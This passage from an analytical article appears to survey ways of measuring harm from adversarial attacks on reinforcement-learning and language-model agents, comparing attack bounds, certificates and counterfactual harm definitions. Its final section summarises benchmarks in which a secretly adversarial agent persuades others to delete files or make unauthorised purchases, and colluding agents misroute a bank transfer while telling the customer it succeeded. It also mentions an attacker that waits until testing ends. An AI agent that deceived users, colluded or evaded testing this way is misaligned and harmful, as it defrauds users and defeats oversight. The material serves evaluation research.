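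Under constant attack, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse, and lost far more in Qbert and Space Invaders at the largest budgets. In Asteroids and Road Runner, A2C's running total did not fall, and may have risen slightly. When the attacks came at random moments, PPO had higher forecasts than A2C, but its lead was significant only in Pong because the intervals overlapped in the other games.

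PPO scores higher than A2C in every one of these games without an attack, so it has more points to lose. This makes it less clear that A2C tends to be more robust, as Fujimoto and colleagues conclude. Overlapping prediction intervals are also weak evidence that two agents are equally good, because these intervals include the ordinary variation in future scores and stay wide even when the tester knows both averages precisely.

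The study measures only returns. One of its experiments used groups of five agents that manage electricity use in buildings, and replaced some of the agents partway through. The reward included a penalty for breaching voltage limits, but the plots show only total performance, so readers cannot tell from them whether a fall came from wasted electricity or unsafe voltages.

The controlled method applies directly to any property with a numerical value for each episode, such as delay or energy use. It would be especially useful for damage that builds up between episodes, such as battery wear. The forecasts are less suited to rare events. An event that occurs in 2% of episodes has a 36% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50, and a trend fitted to those 50 zeros would predict that it never occurs. Fujimoto and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach does not account for nondeterministic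 environments.

### One attack gives only a lower bound

A tester tries only a few of the attacks that the budget allows, so the shift under any one of them is a lower bound on the worst shift an attacker could cause. An estimate of the shift from a finite sample can exceed this worst shift by chance, so a cautious tester would report the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval.

The bound can be far too low if the attack was designed to affect something else. Liu and colleagues tried an attack from Zhang and colleagues that changes the action probabilities as much as possible. It was effective at reducing their robots' reward but failed to raise the safety cost, and in Car-Circle it did worse than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot that earns less reward may also stay away from dangerous places.

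They then improved the attack by using it only when the cost critic predicted danger. The table compares the resulting safety costs with the higher of the costs under their own max-cost and max-reward attacks. All the attacks had the same budget.

| Task | No attack | Improved action attack | Higher of max-cost and max-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 3.7 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 1.8 | 79.0 |
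| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.5 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 21.9 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 29.0 | 24.1 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 5.3 | 80.6 |

A tester who used only the improved action attack on Car-Run would have reported a rise of 3.5 in the safety cost, even though the same budget allowed a rise of at least 184.

An attack designed to target the right property is not guaranteed to find the worst case either. Liu and colleagues trained another group of drones with random noise in their observations. On the Run task, the max-cost attack raised these drones' average cost only to 0.04, so they looked almost immune. But the max-reward attack raised it to 33.3, and the improved action attack to 31.4.

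Liu and colleagues prove that if an agent stays safe under the max-cost attack, it is safe under every attack within the budget. But the proof assumes a perfect max-cost attacker, and the drone results show how much an attacker that relies on a learned critic can miss. For each property, a tester should try several attacks, choose the one that causes the largest shift, and measure its shift again on new episodes.

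### Do reward certificates cover other properties?

A certificate is a proven limit on what any attack within a budget can do, so it gives an upper bound on the worst shift, while a measured attack gives a lower bound. Model checking provides one for small known models. For larger tasks, most certificates concern the return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean return from below, and *CROP* (2021) bounds the mean and percentiles of the return.

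The strongest case for extending them comes from Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy receives it. The attacker has a total budget $B$ for the whole episode, which limits the square root of the sum of all its squared changes. Take any yes-or-no property of the episode, and let $p$ be its probability without an attack. Under any attack within the budget, the probability $q$ satisfies

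$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right) \leq q \leq \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$.

Kumar and colleagues use this result to certify rewards, but the proof also holds for properties that don't involve reward, such as a collision or blood arriving late. A tester can therefore use unattacked episodes to bound what an attack could do, and a longer test gives a tighter bound. The table covers the case where the tester saw no collisions, and it uses the upper 95% limit for $p$.

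| Unattacked episodes, no collisions | Limit on $p$ | Limit on $q$, $B/\sigma = 0.5$ | $B/\sigma = 1$ | $B/\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 2% | 6% | 15% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 8% |

Numerical properties are also within reach, because a delay amounts to a series of yes-or-no questions: is it over 1 minute, over 2 minutes, and so on. Bounding each answer bounds the whole distribution. Kumar and colleagues do this for the return, starting from a band around the sampled cumulative curve. With 95% confidence, the true curve lies within

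$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}}$$

of the one sampled from $m$ episodes. This is 1.4 percentage points for the 10,000 episodes they used, but 19 points for 50 episodes. To bound an average delay from above, the tester also needs a longest possible delay. Otherwise, the band leaves room for a 1% chance of a delay of any length.

The certificate covers only the agent with the added noise, which may behave worse than the original even when nobody attacks it. Useful guarantees are also harder to get for long episodes. If an attacker can change each of four numbers by 0.05 at each of 200 steps, the total budget $B$ is $0.05 \times \sqrt{800} \approx 1.4$. Reducing $B/\sigma$ to 1 then requires noise $\sigma$ about 28 times as large as the attacker's change to any one number. Kumar and colleagues got useful guarantees for a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, but found that the certificates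 do not scale to a full game.

The limits can also be much too pessimistic for a particular agent. Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents and did far less damage than the certificates allowed, but they could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the safety cost that needs no added noise. If the attack can change the action probabilities by at most $d$ in any state, and each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost under attack is at most

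$$\kappa + 2d\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p_{\max} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the permitted cost and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost cannot exceed 100, and the formula gives less than 100 only when $d$ is below about 0.0025. The guarantee covers a property other than reward, but only for agents whose actions an attacker can hardly influence.

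### Attacks that begin after the test

A tester who measures a shift knows when the attack is active, but someone testing an agent before deployment may not know whether an attacker already has access to its observations. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a finite black-box test, in which the tester sees only what the system does, cannot rule out an attacker who waits for the tester to approve the system before attacking.

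The proof assumes that the attacker changes nothing the tester can observe until the agent is approved. It also assumes that approval is permanent, and that the attacker can tell when it happens and keeps its access. Under these conditions, a longer or stricter test does not solve the problem. The operator has to either keep monitoring the agent and be able to stop it, or cut off the attacker's access.

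A certificate like Kumar and colleagues' covers an attacker who waits, because it holds for every attack within the budget, whenever the attack starts. But a real attacker may exceed that budget, and the certificate no longer applies if the agent or its environment changes after the test.

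## When a shift in outcomes is a harm

A tester can be certain that an attack shifted outcomes, and measure the shift precisely, without knowing whether it harmed anyone. Showing that the outcome distribution changed takes only enough episodes with and without the attack. Showing that it changed for the worse also requires knowing which outcomes people prefer, and showing that the attack harmed someone requires knowing what would have happened to that person without it.

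An attack that makes a delivery agent more punctual improves the distribution of outcomes, but it may still delay one customer's parcel. An attack can even harm people without changing the distribution.

### Harm compared with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn a common philosophical view of harm into a formula. On this view, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a stated default, which for an attack would normally be no attack. Let $Y_1$ be the outcome under attack and $Y_0$ the outcome that would have occurred without it in the same circumstances. Let $U$ be the affected person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them. The expected harm is

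$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; U(Y_0) - U(Y_1))\right]$$

Cases in which the person does at least as well under attack count as zero. Swapping $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ gives the expected benefit, $B$. In any one case either the harm or the benefit is zero, so

$$B - H = \mathbb{E}[U(Y_1)] - \mathbb{E}[U(Y_0)]$$

The change in average utility therefore measures only the difference between benefit and harm. It is zero both for an attack that affects nobody and for one that does a great deal of harm and an equal amount of good.

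Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues assume that a patient's response to either treatment is unrelated to whether the patient would have recovered without it.

| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
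|---|---|---|
| Recovers, and would have recovered untreated | 50% | 40% |
| Dies, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |
| Recovers, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20% | 10% |

Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, so a record of who recovered cannot distinguish them. If recovery has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.4.

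### The same number of cold homes

Suppose a controller heats 100 homes and, on a cold night, cannot supply ten of them. An attacker falsifies its observations, and it leaves ten different homes without heating instead. Ten homes are now worse off and ten are better off, but a home picked at random still has a 10% chance of being cold. The mean and every tail average therefore stay the same, and every distance between the distributions of outcomes with and without the attack is zero.

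The number of cold homes is compatible with anything from no harm to ten harmed homes:

| Number of homes | Same ten cold | Unrelated | Different ten cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm with or without the attack | 90 | 81 | 80 |
| Cold only because of the attack | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Warm only because of the attack | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Cold with or without the attack | 10 | 1 | 0 |

In every column, ten homes are cold with the attack and ten without it. If a warm home has a utility of 1 and a cold one 0, the expected harm per home ranges from 0 to 0.1. More generally, if the probability of a bad outcome is $p$ without the attack and $q$ with it, the share of people whom the attack makes worse off is between $\max(0, q-p)$ and $\min(q, 1-p)$. When an attack makes the bad outcome more likely, the property impact that Gross and colleagues compute is the lower limit.

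Richens and colleagues use the same kind of reshuffling to prove that harm can rise or fall while the probability of every outcome under every action stays the same. The proof requires that outcomes be uncertain and that each action's best outcome be better than the other's worst. They also prove that, under similar conditions, any objective computed only from circumstances, actions and outcomes, such as the average return, will favour a needlessly harmful action in some environment. A better reward function could have measured the loss of safety in Liu and colleagues' robots, which became unsafe while their reward stayed the same or rose, but a reward for the number of warm homes cannot depend on which homes lost their heating because of the attack.

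The Wasserstein distance gives only a lower bound on how much individual homes changed. If home $i$ is at $x_i$ degrees without the attack and $y_i$ degrees with it, then

$$W \leq \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

To compute $W$, a tester can sort both lists from coldest to warmest, match them in that order and average the gaps. No other matching gives a smaller average, including the one that pairs each home with itself. Sorting discards which home each temperature belongs to. If warm homes are at 20 °C and cold ones at 10 °C, the two sorted lists are identical and $W$ is 0, even though 20 homes changed by 10 degrees, an average of 2 degrees per home.

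For some shifts, the two distributions determine the harm almost exactly. One example is the delivery agent whose frequent 5-minute delays become rare 50-minute ones. The average harm per delivery is at least 0.9 minutes, which is the part of the Wasserstein distance that comes from later deliveries. It is at most 1 minute, because only 2% of deliveries are late under attack, each by 50 minutes.

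Comparing each home's own record over many nights would reveal the harm if the same ten homes were cold every night without the attack and a different ten were cold every night with it. The comparison would not reveal the harm if the outage moved around. Suppose that each night an outage hits one of ten blocks of ten homes at random, and the attack moves it to the next block. Each home is still cold one night in ten on average, and the joint distribution over all 100 homes is unchanged, but every night ten homes lose heating that they would have had without the attack.

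The formula gives this attack a harm of 0.1 per home because it compares what happened on a given night with what would have happened without the attack, rather than comparing the risks beforehand. One could object that the attack harms nobody, since each household faces the same 10% risk as before and would have no reason to prefer either arrangement if it had to choose in advance.

In a simulator, a tester can measure this harm with paired runs, which give each home's temperature on the same night with and without the attack. The measured harm depends on what the simulator's random draws represent. If a draw stands for a burst pipe in a particular street, it should mean the same thing in both runs. If it only picks an entry from a list that the attack has reordered, the paired runs may show homes losing their heat merely because of the reordering. Two simulators with identical probabilities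 can therefore produce different measurements of the harm. Outside a simulator, nobody can observe the same home on the same night both with and without an attack.

### Disputes over the comparison

A household left in the cold will judge the attack by comparing its night with one without an attack. The heating company might answer that 30 homes went cold on such nights before it installed the controller, so the controller is an improvement even when attacked. Both comparisons may be correct, but the company's shows whether installing the controller helped, not what the attack did.

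*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a similar dispute in a hospital. An automated system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human diagnosis, which would probably have saved the patient. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Beckers and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the default open, because their definition can then represent this disagreement. Richens and colleagues also treat the default as part of the question, much as a medical trial has to state what its control group received.

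The two definitions use different kinds of default. For Richens and colleagues it is an action, and for Beckers and colleagues it is a level of utility, $d$. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the harm of an actual outcome $o$ relative to an alternative $o'$ as

$$\max\left(0,\; \min(d,\, U(o')) - U(o)\right)$$

They consider every alternative outcome that the action, rather than some other action, prevented, and take the largest result. Suppose that utility is simply the temperature and the default $d$ is 18 °C. An attack that cools a home from 24 °C to 20 °C then does no harm under their definition, but 4 degrees of harm under Richens and colleagues' formula. For a fall from 20 °C to 10 °C, their definition gives 8 degrees and the formula gives 10. The two definitions agree on both cases if $d$ is instead the temperature the home would have had without the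 attack.

Richens and colleagues object to a fixed threshold for harm because someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich. Beckers and colleagues could set the threshold, or default, at the full jackpot, since they allow it to vary with the context. Richens and colleagues reply that in some cases the only suitable default is one chosen because it produces the desired result.

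The definitions also give different results for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, instead of 0% and 10%, because they compare each treatment with all the alternatives, not only with no treatment. After treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, which gives the 16%. The 20% figure for treatment 2 corresponds to everyone it kills, including those who would have died anyway. Richens and colleagues reply that treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would, and that medicine usually describes a missed cure as a smaller benefit, not a harm.

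Comparing an attack with every alternative could mean comparing it with the most helpful false observation the attacker might have sent. The attacker would then seem to harm people by failing to help them. Setting $d$ to the utility without the attack prevents this, because no alternative can count for more than $d$.

### Losses that would have happened anyway

If a second attacker would have cut off the same home an hour later, the household would have had a cold night anyway. Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the first attack then shows hardly any harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp, killing everyone, when rebels were about to attack it. Most people would say that the drone harmed the refugees, even though the rebels would have killed them otherwise.

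Beckers and colleagues handle this with a definition of causation that allows some facts to be held as they actually were. The rebels did not kill the refugees. If that fact is held fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees survive, so the bombing caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues instead distinguish an action's total harm from its direct harm, which excludes the action's effect on what others do. A tester with a simulator can compute both. Ordinary paired runs give the total harm. For the direct harm, the tester also has to keep the second attacker inactive in the unattacked run, as it was in the attacked run.

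Holding facts fixed can also imply harm where there seems to be none. In Richens and colleagues' counterexample, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier instead. Beckers and colleagues' definition counts the officer's inaction as a harm because it holds fixed that the second sniper did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. Richens and colleagues consider this wrong because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

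They acknowledge the criticism that they give no rule for choosing between total and direct harm. They reply that people mean different things by harm, so the person asking has to choose. A tester who reports both figures can leave the choice to the reader.

### Gains, losses and whose utility counts

In the heating example, the benefit to ten homes offsets the harm to the other ten, so someone who wants only the highest average utility would be indifferent to the attack. Richens and colleagues give harm extra weight by subtracting $\lambda$ times the harm from the utility, where $\lambda$ expresses how strongly someone wants to avoid causing harm. With $\lambda = 1$, the attack is as bad as one that leaves five more homes cold and warms none, because each of those five would count once as lost utility and once as harm.

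Giving weight to harm can change a decision while lowering the average outcome only slightly. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

Adding up the harm still leaves out who suffers it. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most people would object more strongly if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if they were picked at random, even though the total harm is the same.

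People also care about how a risk is spread. Heidari and co-authors, whose proposal Beckers and colleagues discuss, apply a weighting function $w$ to each person's probability of harm before adding them up. Suppose one attack always leaves the same home cold, and another picks one of 100 homes at random. Both leave one home cold. If people ignore small risks, so that $w(0.01) = 0$ and $w(1) = 1$, only the attack on the same home counts as harmful. If they exaggerate small risks, so that $w(0.01) = 0.05$ and $w(1) = 1$, the random attack counts as five times as harmful as the other. Beckers and colleagues point out that people do both, depending on the situation, so no single weighting function explains all their judgements.

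Somebody has to set the utilities for all these calculations. Suppose a night without heating does 1 unit of harm to an ordinary household and 5 to a household with a newborn. An attack that moves the outage from ten ordinary homes to ten with newborns does 50 units of harm and 10 of benefit, although the number of cold homes is the same. Richens and colleagues use the affected person's own preferences, which the agent's designers may not know. Comparing one household's units with another's is a further judgement, and Beckers and colleagues note that simply adding the units together assumes they are comparable.

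The philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved notions. A tester can partly do this by reporting how many homes became colder or warmer, by how many degrees, and compared with what. The tester still has to assume that people would rather be warm, but doesn't have to decide how many degrees in one home make up for a degree in another.

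### Harm from attacks on language-model agents

Researchers who attack agents built from language models often report harm directly. The two studies below give existing language models written roles and access to tools, instead of training them on the task by reinforcement learning. The companies that make such models usually use some reinforcement learning to train them, but these agents do not collect a return in each episode that an attack could lower.

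Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built a test called BAD-ACTS. It has five simulated settings in which several agents work together: travel planning, personal assistance, financial journalism, programming and debate. One agent secretly tries to persuade the others to carry out a specific harmful action, such as buying something without permission or deleting the user's files. The core set has 238 such actions, and another 699 are available for training attackers and defences. Each agent takes a turn as the adversary, except in cases where it could perform the action itself.

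The attacks succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to carry out the harmful actions. Fixed rules determined whether an action had taken place. In a sample of 100 runs, the rules matched human judgments 98% of the time, compared with 80% for a language model judge.

This measure is a success rate, so it doesn't show the distribution of damage people suffered. An unauthorised message counts as much as an action that puts the user in danger. The rate also doesn't show how often agents would have done the same without an adversary. This missing baseline matters little for deleting files, which a working assistant should rarely do unasked, but it matters more for including false information, which language models also do by mistake.

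In *HARP* (May 2026), Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues compare attacked and unattacked runs of a system in which seven specialist agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, handle bank transfers and investments. They restore the same database before each run, so a transfer in one run cannot affect the other. They test twelve attack scenarios, each with 100 requests, half of them designed to trigger the attack.

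They score how far each agent's output in the attacked run deviates from its output in the clean run. The score is the average of one rule-based and two AI ratings. The rules compare the numbers, wording, names and decisions in the two outputs. Local harm is the sum of the scores for the agents under attack, and global harm is the sum for all agents that took part. "Harm amplification" is global harm divided by local harm. They also give each run a separate impact score, from 0 to 1, for how badly it went. The table gives averages with no defence.

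| Attack | Success rate | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Impact, clean run | Impact, attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent compromised | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Several agents collude | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Shared information corrupted | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or recurring attack | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

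Which attack is worst depends on the measure. Corrupting shared information succeeds most often, compromising one agent has the highest amplification, and delayed attacks have the greatest impact.

Amplification depends partly on how many agents the attacker targets. If six agents all deviate equally, the ratio of global to local harm is 6 when the attacker targets one of them and 2 when it targets three. Subtracting local from global harm avoids this division and still ranks the attack on a single agent highest, at 0.65 compared with 0.34 to 0.44 for the other attacks. But that attack also leaves more untargeted agents whose deviations can add to the difference.

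The amplification ratio can fall even when global harm does not. In the scenario where one agent reports false stock prices, a defence called IntegrityGuard reduced the ratio from 3.4 to 1.5. Global harm stayed at 0.55, and the ratio fell because local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Local harm probably rose because the defence replaces suspicious outputs with a blocking message, which also deviates from the clean run. The defence did help, as it reduced the attack's success rate from 44% to 6%.

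The quantities Rahman and colleagues call local and global harm therefore measure change. The rule-based rating would count a corrected mistake or a harmless rewording as harm. Language models can also give different answers to the same request, and the procedure doesn't include a second clean run to show how much the agents deviate by chance. The rise in the impact score between the clean and attacked runs is closer to counterfactual harm, because the score measures how badly a run went. But the rise is a difference between two averages, so requests that went better under attack can cancel out those that went worse.

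Rahman and colleagues use a clean run with the same defence in place as their default, which leaves out harm done by the defence itself. In the collusion scenarios, the system handled 98% of harmless requests properly with no defence and 60% with IntegrityGuard. They report this drop as a separate loss of usefulness, but a customer might call it harm if the defence blocked their legitimate transfer.

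The results are success rates and averages per request, not distributions. Some are based on few cases, because the delayed attack is active only on every third request. One of its success rates, 18.75%, corresponds to 3 of 16 requests and is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 46%.

A tester could measure harm more directly from the stored records. In one example, a customer asks to send $3,875 to a particular account, but the attacked system sends it to a different account and tells the customer that the transfer went through as requested. A stranger now has the $3,875 that the intended recipient should have, so the total across all accounts is the same as after a correct transfer. Rahman and colleagues save the database for every run, so a tester could compare each account's balance with its balance in the clean run and calculate who lost money and how much.
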